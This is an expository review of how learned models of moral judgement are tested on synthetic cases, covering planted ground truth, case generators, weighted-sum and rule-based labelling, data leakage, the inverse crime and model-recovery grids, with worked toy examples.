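# Evaluating learned models of moral judgement on synthetic cases: how the ground truth is made and what accuracy shows

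## Why learned models of moral judgement are tested on invented cases

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence research concerned with programs that judge what is right or predict what people would judge to be right. Some of these programs follow rules written by a person. A popular choice is Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment in which Winfield and colleagues built this law into a small mobile robot and tested whether it would stop a second robot, standing in for a human, from reaching a virtual hole.

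A learned machine-ethics model is trained on examples instead of being given written rules. Each example describes a choice or act and supplies an answer, and training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers match most of those supplied. Guarini's early neural network learned this way to classify acts of killing and of letting die as acceptable or unacceptable. Delphi, a much larger and much criticised model, did the same for everyday situations. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) places written rules and pure learning at the two ends of a continuum. Written rules are easy to inspect, but they can contradict one another and are hard to complete, because nobody has a definition of "harm" that would serve a robot in every situation. Learning picks up preferences that people cannot easily put into words, but it needs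 many examples and offers no guarantees.

If a program is meant to follow a written rule, testers can compare it with the rule and sometimes prove that the two agree. Another team did this for Winfield's robot, using software that checks every possible run of the modelled system. A learned model has no specification apart from its examples, so to find out whether it has learned anything, someone must produce more examples, with answers, and test it on them.

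### A case, a label and a score

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, provide a convenient specimen. It comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. The car can stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians who are crossing against the signal, or it can swerve and kill its three passengers, a child and two adults. The learner, meaning the model under training and test, receives no picture and no story. It receives counts of who survives under each choice, of which these are a few:

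| Feature | Saved if the car swerves | Saved if the car stays |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | 0 |
| Young | 0 | 1 |
| Crossing on a red light | 3 | 0 |
| Passenger | 0 | 3 |

The counts come with a label, which is 1 if the respondent chose to swerve and 0 if they chose to stay. A fixed table condenses the 24 counts in the full description into 18 broader features, such as *female*, *old* and *doctor*. The learner then fits a weight to each feature so that the weighted totals favour the choice the person made.

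Whoever writes a list of this kind has already decided which facts matter. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection to tests of language models in which the written scenarios highlight the morally relevant features. They suspect that such tests substantially overestimate moral reasoning, because picking the relevant facts out of a noisy situation is a large part of the skill. The objection is stronger for a table of counts, which contains no irrelevant facts.

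Researchers divide their labelled cases into training, validation and test sets before they start. They use the training set to adjust the numbers inside the model, and the separate validation set to make choices such as how long to train or which version of the model to keep. They hold back the test set until they have made those choices, because a model chosen for doing well on certain cases will look better on those cases than it really is. Kim and colleagues trained on the first eight of each respondent's thirteen judgements and tested on the remaining five.

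Accuracy is the share of test cases on which the learner's answer matches the label. The largest sample in that experiment had 128 respondents and so 640 test judgements, of which a learner with 95 per cent accuracy would have matched 608. How impressive that is depends on the mix of labels. If 600 of the 640 had been "stay", a program that always answered "stay" would have scored almost 94 per cent. It is therefore useful that Kim and colleagues also ran three simpler models, which show how much of the score comes from treating respondents as individuals and how much from sharing information among them as members of a group.

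### Three things called synthetic

The word "synthetic" covers three kinds of data in this literature, and a high score means something different for each.

Often the cases are invented, but people label them. The Moral Machine's scenes combine twenty characters at random, and most have never happened, but real visitors judge them. For the ETHICS dataset, which Zhong and colleagues describe, researchers wrote everyday situations to fit five ethical perspectives, collected judgements from English speakers in several countries, and kept only the situations where the choice was clear. A model that scores well on such data can predict what people say about made-up situations.

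A researcher can also let a formula or rule supply the labels. Before any training, the researcher fixes some weights, or some conditions under which an act counts as permitted. These are called the planted ground truth. A program called the generator then produces cases and uses the planted ground truth to label each one. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) used a generator to test a model of how people divide scarce humanitarian aid. The generator simulated 5.6 million sessions and produced 104 million responses without human participants.

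Lastly, a language model may write the cases, and sometimes the labels as well. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate the moral competence of language models, describes this as an emerging trend. Some of the studies it cites generate new dilemmas during the test itself, so the model being tested is less likely to have seen them in its training data than cases from a public benchmark. But when a language model also labels the cases, no one has written down the rule behind the labels, and there may not be one.

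### Why researchers invent the answers

One reason to test on invented cases is that human judgements are scarce. Nowak's questionnaire has 27 core dilemmas and takes about forty minutes. Before launch it had collected 46 sessions and 206 responses from twelve people, six of whom finished, and Nowak set all of it aside as internal testing. He cites a rule of thumb that a neural choice model needs at least 50 observations per weight. The small neural part of AllotNet has 2,353 weights, so it would need about 118,000 observations, but Nowak expects the real study to yield several thousand comparisons in each stratum of its sample. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) argues more generally that user studies are expensive on a large scale and that a simulation can serve as a first-level evaluation.

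The Moral Machine had collected over 30 million responses by October 2017, which is enough for some purposes, but it has little data on each visitor. A typical session has thirteen scenarios, so a single visitor's values, represented by eighteen weights, must be estimated from thirteen answers. Other visitors' answers help only under the assumption that visitors resemble one another.

People also disagree about moral questions, and it is not obvious whose answers should count as correct. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer et al., 2020) considers ordinary opinion, professional ethicists and the law as possible sources. Ordinary opinion is split over abortion and euthanasia, and even broad agreement proves little, since much of the world once agreed that slavery was acceptable. Professional ethicists also disagree on fundamental questions. The law does not cover most of daily morality;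 lying, for instance, is usually legal. *MoReBench*, a benchmark for moral reasoning in language models, contrasts moral dilemmas, which may have several defensible answers, with problems in mathematics and code, which often have an objectively correct one.

Taking a vote does not solve the problem. Snoswell and colleagues point out that different ways of aggregating judgements give different results, which may also be inconsistent. Suppose three people rank a child, a nurse and a farmer for the last place in a shelter. Their rankings, from first to last, are: child, nurse, farmer; nurse, farmer, child; and farmer, child, nurse. A majority then prefers the child to the nurse, the nurse to the farmer, and the farmer to the child. A model that gives each person in need of shelter a single score cannot reproduce all three of these majority labels, and there seems to be little reason to want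 it to.

Tolmeijer et al. observe that true dilemmas are rare in ordinary life and that in many domains experts and the public largely agree on what adequate behaviour is. A test could use only cases on which people largely agree, as ETHICS does, but it would show rather little about how a learner trades off conflicting considerations, which is what the weights are supposed to capture.

The most serious reason for using invented cases is that researchers can observe a person's choices but not the weight that person gives to age or to obeying the signal. Plentiful data and perfect agreement would not change this. In Nowak's words, on real preference data "any model output is a hypothesis". Kim and colleagues, for example, fitted their model to 99 Danish respondents and estimated a set of weights for each, but no record exists of the respondents' real weights. As indirect support, they found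 that 1,727 American respondents took longer over the scenarios that the model rated close to a toss-up. This is encouraging, though a model with moderately wrong weights could pick out many of the same hard cases.

A planted ground truth removes this obstacle. Nowak fixed the structure of his population, including its moral types and biases, before training began, and kept it in files that the training code never reads. He could then compare the structure the model inferred with the one he had planted. Agreement between the two is called recovery, which differs from accuracy because accuracy compares only the answers.

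Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two tasks that evaluations of moral reasoning tend to conflate. The first is predicting the distribution of judgements that a given population would produce on a question. The second is deriving a judgement from the principles of a stated moral theory, with a justification that follows from those principles and the relevant facts. A model may match the population without producing a valid argument, or argue correctly from a theory that the population rejects. Kierans and colleagues find no broadly usable ground truth for the second task, so each benchmark builds its own. A program that generates invented cases can supply ground truth for both tasks, because the formula it uses to label the cases can represent either a population's preferences or a set of principles. However, the population is then imaginary, and the principles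 are only those that the researcher managed to write as a program.

### How machine-ethics systems are usually evaluated

Systems that make moral judgements often go unevaluated. Tolmeijer et al. found that over half of the systems in their survey had either no evaluation or an informal one, such as a walk through a few example scenarios. The rest were split about evenly between tests and formal proofs. At that time, only about a tenth of the papers relied purely on learning. Five years later, Zhong and colleagues still found no standard metric, and many researchers set their own criteria. Nearly half of the papers they examined on systems with written rules had no evaluation. Most papers on learned systems did have one, usually a comparison with human judgements. This may be because learned models already come with labelled cases, and holding some back for testing takes little effort.

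The figures for language models are fuller. Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025, and their counts include the following overlapping categories.

| Practice | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for a verdict on each case | 68 | 99% |
| Use a fixed set of test cases | 66 | 96% |
| Compare verdicts with a reference standard | 52 | 75% |
| Use artificial dilemmas | 37 | 54% |
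| Assess the quality of the reasoning | 27 | 39% |
| Use cases found in the real world | 14 | 20% |
| Ask whether verdicts fall within reasonable bounds | 10 | 15% |

The reference standards range from crowd workers' annotations to expert opinion. None of the 69 papers investigated whether a model's stated reasons produced its verdict. Snoswell and colleagues conclude that the field should largely give up on moral ground truth, which they think is unattainable outside extreme cases, and instead assess whether a model's verdicts are reasonable, consistent and well justified.

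Critics object to answer keys that are falsely presented as settling what is right. A planted key need not be presented that way. Its labels are correct by construction, but only about what the generator does with a given case. A researcher who uses one has therefore replaced a question that has no agreed answer with a much narrower one whose answer is known.

Suppose a learner scores 95 per cent on cases of this kind, which means it gave the same answer as the generator on 19 of every 20 test cases. It may have learned the generator's rule, or something simpler that happens to agree with the rule on the cases tested. The score alone doesn't show which. It also doesn't measure agreement with human judgement, because nobody has yet asked people what ought to be done in these cases.

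## How a generating model produces cases and labels

A generator can be a very short program. Its designer chooses the features that describe a case, writes a sampler to produce cases, and fixes the weights or rules that determine the answers. Many designers also simulate a population of judges whose choices are partly random. The program labels each case, and the designer splits the cases into training and test sets and stores the planted ground truth where the training code can't access it. At nearly every step the designer takes a position on some moral question, even though much of the work looks like routine programming.

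### Features and the case sampler

A Moral Machine case counts the survivors under each choice. Kim and colleagues use a table to condense these counts into 18 features, and this table already contains a moral claim. A female doctor adds one to *female* and one to *doctor*, so being both always counts for exactly as much as the two added together. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) fitted data from the same website but kept the twenty character types as separate features, which gives the female doctor a weight of her own. The paper concedes that the choice of features may be contentious, expresses doubt about whether gender and profession should help to determine who lives, and points out that the scenes leave out probabilities and degrees of harm.

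Whoever writes the feature list also assumes that judges use only the listed features. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) call this the complete information assumption in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. It always holds for a simulated judge, which has no other information. A real respondent might also consider something not on the list, such as a relative or why the brakes failed.

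The case sampler determines which conflicts come up and how often. The Moral Machine mixes scenes that isolate one contrast, such as old against young, with scenes of randomly chosen characters. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) simulated participants for the same task. It put between zero and five people on each side and made the two sides equal in number 75 per cent of the time, to avoid lopsided comparisons that the head count would settle. That is sensible for studying age or profession, but a simulated judge then seldom has to choose between a larger group and a smaller one with traits the judge favours, which many people would call the central question in such a crash.

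*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a paper on collective consent, samples cases without reference to real scenes. It draws 10,000 pairs of outcomes, each described by 24 numbers chosen independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, so an outcome may contain 0.4 of a doctor and −0.7 of a pedestrian. The formula can process these numbers, and they are good enough for comparing one set of weights with another. But agreement on such pairs may differ from agreement on scenes that could occur, where the counts are whole numbers and some combinations are impossible.

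### Weights, judges and chance

The generator next needs a way to get from features to an answer. Kim and colleagues use a weighted sum. Multiplying each feature of an option by a weight and adding up the products gives the option's utility:

u(option) = w · F(option) = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + w₁₈F₁₈

Utility here is only a score. Keswani and colleagues point out that using one doesn't commit anybody to utilitarianism, since a feature can record a patient's past misbehaviour as well as the years of life a transplant would add.

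A designer who uses a weighted sum assumes additivity, meaning that each feature contributes a fixed amount whatever the other features are. In "The Additive Fallacy" (1988), the philosopher Shelly Kagan argued that the weight of one consideration can depend on another, and that the moral status of an act is not always a sum of separate contributions. Someone might, for example, care more about a patient's dependants if the patient is young. A designer can include this by adding a term for the combination. Keswani and colleagues also cite experiments by Cohen and Ahn in which models from the exponential family often fitted people's answers to moral dilemmas best. Additivity is therefore convenient, but there is some evidence against it as a description of people. It also implies that enough of one valued feature will outweigh any other, so an absolute prohibition fits only if its weight exceeds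 anything the remaining features could add up to.

One set of weights describes one judge. To describe a population, Kim and colleagues assume that each person's weights come from a normal distribution:

wᵢ ~ Normal(wᵍ, Σᵍ)

Here wᵍ holds the group's average weights. The covariance matrix Σᵍ describes how much members differ on each feature and which weights tend to go together. For instance, a person who gives a high weight to infants probably gives a high weight to pregnant women too. Kim and colleagues fitted this distribution to real answers, but a researcher can also use it to generate data by drawing weights for an imaginary person and simulating that person's choices in some cases. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* did this with ten features and no correlation between a voter's deviations from the average weights.

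Using a single normal distribution assumes that most people hold views close to the average. In a society where half the people would always save the elderly and the other half would always save the young, the average view is indifference, which nobody holds. A designer who wants a divided society has to create separate groups, as Nowak did with his eight moral types. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* instead treats each of 137 countries as a single voter, with weights fitted to its Moral Machine responses. This starts from real answers but removes all disagreement within a country. The paper also drops any country whose fitted model got fewer than half of its training answers right, and these are presumably among the countries that the weighted sum describes worst.

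Simulated judges usually use the same weights for every case, but Keswani and colleagues doubt that people do. They cite a study by Boestler and colleagues in which participants made 60 hypothetical kidney-allocation comparisons a day over ten sessions. Many participants' weights varied significantly from one session to the next. On some repeated comparisons, between 10 and 18 per cent of answers differed from the participant's usual choice.

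Designers allow for such wavering by adding chance. In the formula that Kim and colleagues use, u₁ is the utility of swerving and u₀ the utility of staying:

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u₁ − u₀)))

The probability of "swerve" is 0.5 when the two options have equal utility, 0.731 when swerving's utility is higher by 1, and 0.953 when it is higher by 3. To produce a label, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and records "swerve" if the number is below this probability. The simulated judge is therefore least consistent when the utilities are close. This agrees with Boestler and colleagues' results, which suggest that participants' answers vary more on comparisons they find difficult.

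Other ways of handling chance reflect different views of what an inconsistent answer is. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* leaves chance out, so each country always picks the option with the higher utility. Keswani and colleagues simulate two kinds of noise. Response noise is a random amount added after the judge has worked out the utilities, so an inconsistent answer is a mistake. Preference noise changes the judge's weights slightly each time, so an inconsistent answer correctly reflects a temporary change in values. Preference noise has more effect when the options differ on many features, because changing a feature's weight matters only if the options differ on that feature.

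The label may also represent a group's choice. In the synthetic experiment of *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, the correct answer to a test case is the winner of an election among five alternatives. Each of 20 simulated voters ranks the alternatives, and an alternative earns a point for every rival ranked below it. The learned weights produced the same winner as the true weights in 84.3 per cent of cases when each voter gave 30 pairwise answers, and in 92.4 per cent when each gave 100. The researchers could not repeat this test on the Moral Machine data, because nobody knows which alternative the 1.3 million real voters would have elected. The correct answers in the synthetic experiment depend on the voting rule as well as the voters' values, so another rule might have produced different winners.

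### A generator with 27 cases

A much smaller generator is enough to show all of this at work. Two patients compete for one treatment, and a case records three differences between them: chance of benefit, waiting time and number of dependants. Each difference is 1 if the first patient has more, −1 if the second has more, and 0 if they are equal. This makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible cases, and the sampler produces them all equally often. There is one judge, whose hidden weights are 2 for benefit, 1 for waiting and 0.5 for dependants. The formula of Kim and colleagues depends only on the gap between the two utilities, so the differences can go straight into it:

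U = 2 × benefit + 1 × waiting + 0.5 × dependants

P(first patient) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U))

In the case (1, −1, 0), the first patient is more likely to benefit, the second has waited longer, and both have the same number of dependants. U is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1, and the probability of choosing the first patient is 0.731. If the generator produces this case 1,000 times, about 731 labels will be for the first patient and 269 for the second. In the case (1, 1, 1), all three factors favour the first patient, U is 3.5, and the probability rises to 0.971.

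| Benefit, waiting, dependants | U | Probability that the first patient is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 3.5 | 0.971 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.818 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 1 | 0.731 |
| (1, −1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.500 |
| (−1, 1, 0) | −1 | 0.269 |

The row (0, 1, 1) resembles a comparison from the kidney study that Keswani and colleagues reproduce. Both patients would gain 25 years of life, but patient A has waited five years and has three elderly dependants, while patient B has waited one year and has none. The participants also saw that A works 10 hours a week and B works 30. The small generator has no feature for working hours, and it would treat a lead of four years on the waiting list the same as a lead of one day.

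The sampler also assumes that all 27 cases are equally common, which makes the effect of each weight easier to see. Most real allocation decisions would not be spread so evenly. On a real waiting list, for example, people who have waited longer might be in worse health and so have a lower chance of benefit, which would make (−1, 1, 0) much more common than (1, 1, 0).

Randomness in this generator imitates human inconsistency and also makes the labels depend on the sizes of the weights. If the judge always chose the patient with the higher total, the labels would reflect only an order of priority. Benefit outweighs the other two features combined, and waiting outweighs dependants, so weights of 100, 10 and 1 would lead to exactly the same choices. A judge with no weights would also make the same choices by comparing chances of benefit first, then waiting time if those are equal, then dependants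 if waiting time is equal too. With random labels, these judges can be distinguished by how often they choose each patient. For example, doubling the weights to 4, 2 and 1 raises the probability for (1, −1, 0) from 0.731 to 0.881. However, the formula cannot distinguish doubled weights from reduced randomness, since both have the same effect on the choices.

### Rules instead of weights

A rule generator has no weights. Its label is true if and only if every one of several conditions holds:

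label = C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₖ

A condition can be a threshold, a set of alternatives of which one is enough, or a requirement with an exception. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) used such conditions to model a fictional welfare benefit and the part of Dutch tort law that determines when a person must repair damage. Their version of tort law has ten yes-or-no facts and five conditions, including damage, causation, unlawfulness and whether the act can be imputed to the person. Two of the conditions depend on whether the person breached a statutory duty, so those two are not independent of each other. The ten facts make 1,024 possible cases, of which 112 involve a duty to repair.

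A rule differs morally from a weighted sum because nothing can compensate for a failed condition. Suppose a hospital gives the first patient priority if and only if that patient has the better chance of benefit and has waited at least as long as the second. This is true of six cases in the 27-case world. It is not true of (1, −1, 0), although the weighted judge favours the first patient there 73 per cent of the time. A larger benefit would not help, because the patient has still waited less. Rights and legal entitlements often seem to work this way, which makes rules a natural choice for generating legal cases. The rule also needs no population, and usually no randomness. Everyone who applies it correctly gets the same answer, so the designer has assumed that hard cases are hard only because people misread the facts or the rule.

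Rules like these tend to produce lopsided labels. In the tort-law domain, a program that always denied the duty would be right in about 89 per cent of all possible cases. Steging and colleagues therefore sampled their ordinary training and test sets so that half of the labels were true. This is common practice, but it makes each true case appear about eight times as often as each false one, so liability is far more common in these sets than among all possible cases.

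The designer must also decide how the false cases fail, which affects the sampler but not the rule. A claimant who meets none of the conditions is easy to reject, whereas one who fails only one condition tests whether the learner has picked up that condition.

### Splitting the cases and guarding the key

How to split the labelled cases into training and test sets depends on what the learner is supposed to do. Kim and colleagues trained and tested on answers from the same respondents, which measures how well a model predicts further answers from people it already has data on. This suits a system that acts on behalf of those same people. Wiedeman and colleagues instead set aside 1,000 of the 3,000 simulated participants in each dataset and tested on them. This test is the relevant one if a system will apply a group's values to members it has never consulted, and relying on it assumes that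 some members' judgements are a fair guide to the rest. Neither split shows how the learner would handle a new kind of dilemma. To test that, the researcher has to keep whole scenarios, or whole combinations of features, out of the training set.

The planted ground truth also has to stay hidden. Nowak kept his from the training code and wrote evaluation scripts that take the location of the answer key as an input, so someone who has never read the key can do the scoring. These precautions make the test fairer, but they don't give the key any more moral authority.

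### How the key leaks

Leakage occurs when information about the answers reaches the learner by a route that would not exist in real use. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) defines it as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the target caused by how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. The paper found 20 reviews, from 17 fields, that documented errors affecting 329 papers, and all 20 reported leakage. Synthetic data do not prevent leakage, because the same person often writes the generator, the learner and the test.

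The crudest leak is a feature computed from the label. If the program that writes out the 27-case data also records the date of treatment, only the chosen patient will have one, and the learner can ignore benefit, waiting and dependants. The order of the patients can also reveal the label. If the program always saves the chosen patient first, the learner can simply pick the first patient. These mistakes are easy to spot in a three-column table but harder to spot among hundreds of features.

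Repeated cases are harder to avoid. A thousand draws from the 27-case generator contain each case about 37 times, so a random split will almost certainly put every case in both the training set and the test set. A lookup table that stores the most frequent label for each case would then do as well as a learner that had worked out the weights. A new random seed would not help, since the generator would produce the same 27 cases. The researcher has to hold out every copy of some cases, and preferably of their mirror images too, because (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) are the same dilemma with the patients swapped.

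Steging and colleagues faced this problem in tort law, where they drew training and test sets of 5,000 from only 1,024 distinct cases. They note that a simple lookup table would probably be enough if every case were available, so they also trained on a set of 500, which contained 35.35 per cent of the distinct cases. That is 362 cases, the same number as all 112 true cases plus 250 false ones. If the set does have this composition, every true case in the test sets had already appeared in training, and only false cases could be new.

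Splitting the data by response can leak information from the training set into the validation set, even when the cases are varied. Nowak shuffled all the usable responses and held back 5 per cent, about 4.9 million, for validation. Each session has about 18 responses, so nearly every held-back answer has others from the same participant in the training set. The questionnaire also draws on a bank of 75 scenarios and six meta-scenarios, so the validation answers concern scenarios that appear many times in the training set. Nowak's model has no separate weights for individual participants and far too few parameters to memorise 93 million choices, so the leak probably raises its validation score only slightly. Even so, the score does not show how well the model would predict answers from new participants or to new scenarios.

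Information about the answers can also reach the learner through shared code. This route is the hardest to notice, because the training program may never read the answer key. Nowak's generator multiplies hidden weights by each option's scores on seven criteria, and the learner receives those same scores as inputs, so it only has to find the weights. The overlap is closer in the part of the system that turns a household's questionnaire into measures of need. Nowak wrote this part by hand and included an index of deprivation in it. He also wrote the planted measure of severity that he checked its output against.

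| Ingredient | Weight in the deprivation index | Weight in the planted severity |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall of income against basic needs | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Poor food consumption | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reliance on strategies for coping with food shortage | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shelter conditions | 0.1 | none |

Two formulas this similar will rank most households in nearly the same order. The check can catch a programming error, but because one person chose both sets of weights, agreement between the formulas is poor evidence that either measures need correctly.

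## When the learner assumes the same form as the generator

A generator and a learner that share no code can still share a form, meaning the kind of equation or rule that turns a case into an answer. The learner then starts with the right form and only has to estimate the numbers in it.

The 27-case generator, with its hidden weights of 2 for benefit, 1 for waiting and 0.5 for dependants, shows how little work this leaves. Suppose a learner uses the generator's formula with the three weights left blank, and receives 1,000 labels for each of three cases. The first patient wins about 881 times in (1, 0, 0), about 731 times in (0, 1, 0) and about 622 times in (0, 0, 1). Running the formula backwards gives the weighted total U as the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses:

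ln(881/119) = 2.00, ln(731/269) = 1.00, ln(622/378) = 0.50

With these three weights, the learner can predict the other 24 cases without having seen them. Its designer built in the assumption that the judge adds considerations together, so the learner did not learn this from the cases.

Now suppose the judge instead goes by waiting time when the patients' chances of benefit differ, and by number of dependants when they are equal. This rule gives a definite answer in 18 of the 27 cases, and no three weights reproduce all 18. The answer to (0, 1, −1) requires dependants to weigh more than waiting, while the answers to (1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1) together require the opposite. A weighted sum can match at most 16 of the 18 answers, or 89 per cent, however many labels the learner is given. The learner would still produce three weights, and they would look just as meaningful as before. A difference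 like this between the learner's form and the generator's is called a mismatch.

### The inverse crime

In physics and engineering, solving an inverse problem means working back from a measurement to its cause, for example from a reflected wave to the position of the mirror. Researchers often test their methods for this on simulated measurements. In a book on scattering theory, Colton and Kress coined the term "inverse crime" for using the same model to simulate the measurements and to work back from them, which avoids mismatch by design. They warned that this could make the problem trivial, and said that the simulating program should have no connection to the one under test.

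Wirgin (2018), in *The inverse crime*, thinks the warning goes too far. He considers a measurement that depends on an unknown quantity p through a linear term and a squared term, with coefficients a₁ and a₂. A solver that includes only the linear term returns

estimate = p + (a₂/a₁)p²

If a₂/a₁ is 0.5 and p is 0.4, the estimate is 0.48, which is 20 per cent too high. The measurement contains no noise, so repeating it would not reduce the error. Wirgin concludes that, for an accurate answer, the solver should be close to the process that produced the data. This is good advice for mirrors, whose physics is well understood, but it is hard to follow for moral judgement because nobody knows the process.

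Wirgin's other argument, that a matched test can fail in an informative way, applies better to moral judgement. When he used the exact equation for a wave of one frequency, he recovered the mirror's true position along with infinitely many false ones, spaced at regular intervals. He could remove this ambiguity by adding a second frequency. Moral choice data have a similar ambiguity, because larger weights and less randomness can produce the same choices. A researcher can discover this from a matched test before recruiting any participants.

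*EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of methods for imaging the inside of an object from electrical measurements, recommends starting with the matched test, and failing it points to a fault in the program. The review then recommends testing on data simulated with an independent model, or at least on a different and finer grid. *AdjointFlow* (2026) follows this practice with a learned solver. Its training data came from one numerical approximation of how waves scatter, and its test data from two coarser approximations.

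However, all three approximations describe the same physics. Changing the numerical method is a reasonable precaution when the underlying law is well established. Moral judgement has no such law, so a comparable precaution would have to change the decision rule the simulated judges use.

### Model recovery

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes two checks for psychologists who fit models to behaviour. In parameter recovery, the researcher simulates data from a model with known parameter values, fits the same model to the data, and compares the fitted values with the known ones. Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a "best-case scenario", since the real process behind behaviour is probably more complex than any model. In model recovery, the researcher simulates data from every candidate model and fits every candidate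 to each set of data. The results form a grid, with generators along one side and learners along the other.

The grid for the treatment example compares two learners. One fits a weighted sum, and the other fits a switching rule: "if the patients are equal on factor A, go by factor B; otherwise go by factor C". The second learner must find which factor belongs in each of the three places, and may use the same factor twice. The percentages are the best accuracy each learner could reach with unlimited data and perfectly consistent judges. They exclude cases that the generator cannot decide, and they assume that a learner guesses when it has no answer.

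| Generator | Weighted-sum learner | Switching learner |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (2, 1, 0.5) | 100% | 96% |
| Switching rule | 89% | 100% |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the matched tests, on which both learners score 100 per cent. In the other two cells, the learner assumes the wrong form and accuracy falls. In the top row it falls by only four percentage points, even though the switching learner has no weights, so a score of 96 per cent is weak evidence that a learner has the right form. A researcher who ran only the top-left test would see a perfect score but would not find out how well the weighted sum predicts other judges.

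Wilson and Collins fill their grids with the share of simulations in which each model fits best, after a penalty for extra parameters. They simulated five models of a person choosing repeatedly between two gambling machines. A one-parameter model always fitted best on its own data, while a four-parameter model did so only 30 per cent of the time. Even so, a best fit by the four-parameter model is stronger evidence that it produced the data. If all five models are equally likely to begin with, the four-parameter model is the true source in 97 per cent of the cases where it fits best, against 54 per cent for the one-parameter model. This is because the one-parameter model also fitted best on about a fifth of the data from the other four models, whereas the four-parameter model almost never fitted best on data it had not produced.

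The grid depends on the parameter values used in the simulation. When Wilson and Collins made the simulated choices less random, the models became much easier to tell apart. A grid built from decisive simulated judges may therefore overstate how well the models can be told apart when real judges are hesitant. It also covers only the models that researchers included. Recent grids can be fairly large. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* (2025) has a twelve-by-twelve grid of models, and *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities* (2025) simulates 200 participants for each of its models.

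### Simulated Moral Machine participants

Wiedeman and colleagues built part of such a grid for moral judgement in 2020. They tested how the model of Kim and colleagues performs when people's weights do not follow a normal distribution. They based the average weights and the covariance matrix roughly on Kim and colleagues' estimates for Danish respondents, and drew one population from a normal distribution. For five more populations, they skewed the distribution of each weight, so that it had a long tail on one side, and increased the average skew from one population to the next. Each population had 3,000 simulated participants, with 1,000 reserved for testing, and each participant judged thirteen scenes.

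They compared three learners with an upper bound, which predicts from the participant's exact weights.

| Predictor | Form supplied in advance | Information about the population | Information about the participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | None | Answers of up to 2,000 others | None |
| Hierarchical Bayesian model | Weighted sum, choice formula, normal distribution | Planted mean and covariance | Some of their answers |
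| Maximum-likelihood model | Weighted sum, choice formula | None | Some of their answers |
| Upper bound | Weighted sum, choice formula | None needed | Exact weights |

The maximum-likelihood model estimates the weights that make a participant's answers most probable. Five of the thirteen answers are held out for testing, which leaves at most eight for estimating eighteen weights. The hierarchical Bayesian model compensates by starting from the population average and moving away from it only as far as the participant's answers justify. The network predicts a choice directly from a description of the scene.

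The paper plots its accuracies without giving figures, but it describes their order. The network beat the Bayesian model in the skewed populations, and the Bayesian model beat the maximum-likelihood model in all six. The network generally improved with more training participants. Giving it eight of a participant's own answers made no significant difference, so Wiedeman and colleagues dropped that step. The network therefore made the same prediction for everyone who faced the same scene. In a second run, the researchers removed chance from the choices, which raised the upper bound to 100 per cent and generally widened the differences between populations.

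Greater skew also made the network more accurate, which slightly surprised Wiedeman and colleagues. They suggest this is because a skewed population has less entropy, meaning its weights vary less. Their published formula for skewing the weights shows how large this effect is. The table shows what the formula does to a weight at a given skew setting, and to the correlation between two weights with the same setting and an initial correlation of 0.5.

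| Skew setting | Width of the range holding the middle 68% of people, in standard deviations | Correlation after skewing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal) | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 2.5 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

At a setting of 2.5, two thirds of the population give a feature practically the same weight, and a few extreme people account for almost all the variance. The settings differed between features, from 0.88 to 4.59 in absolute value in the most skewed population, so the table is only a guide to the scale of the effect. But it suggests that the network did well because treating everyone alike loses little accuracy when nearly everyone is alike. The Bayesian model assumes that people are spread as widely as in a normal distribution with the same variance, so it will tend to attribute chance variation in someone's answers to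 unusual values.

The last column suggests that the Bayesian model had a second disadvantage. Wiedeman and colleagues' method preserves each weight's mean and variance, but it reshapes the weights one at a time, which weakens the correlations between them. The covariance matrix therefore changes, although they write that it is preserved. If their program followed the published formula, the Bayesian model received the wrong correlations for every skewed population. Some of its losses may come from that error rather than from the assumption of normality that the experiment was designed to test.

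The experiment also lacks a useful baseline. Kim and colleagues had compared their model with a simpler one that uses a single set of weights for everybody. In the normal population, individual totals are spread symmetrically around the average total, so the average weights always favour the more popular choice in a scene. No model can do better than predict that choice without information about the individual participant, so the network could at best have equalled a weighted sum with eighteen weights. In the skewed populations it might have done better, but the experiment does not show whether it did.

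Wiedeman and colleagues conclude that a network can learn moral values as well as make moral decisions, and that it needs no assumption about how values lead to decisions. The experiment does not test the first claim, because the network produces choices rather than weights and the researchers did not compare anything inside it with the planted weights. On the second claim, all six populations used the same weighted sum and the same choice formula, apart from the run without chance. No simulated participant followed an absolute prohibition, or cared about one feature only when another was present. The results therefore support only the narrower conclusion that the network handled several distributions of weights when the weights always worked in the same way.

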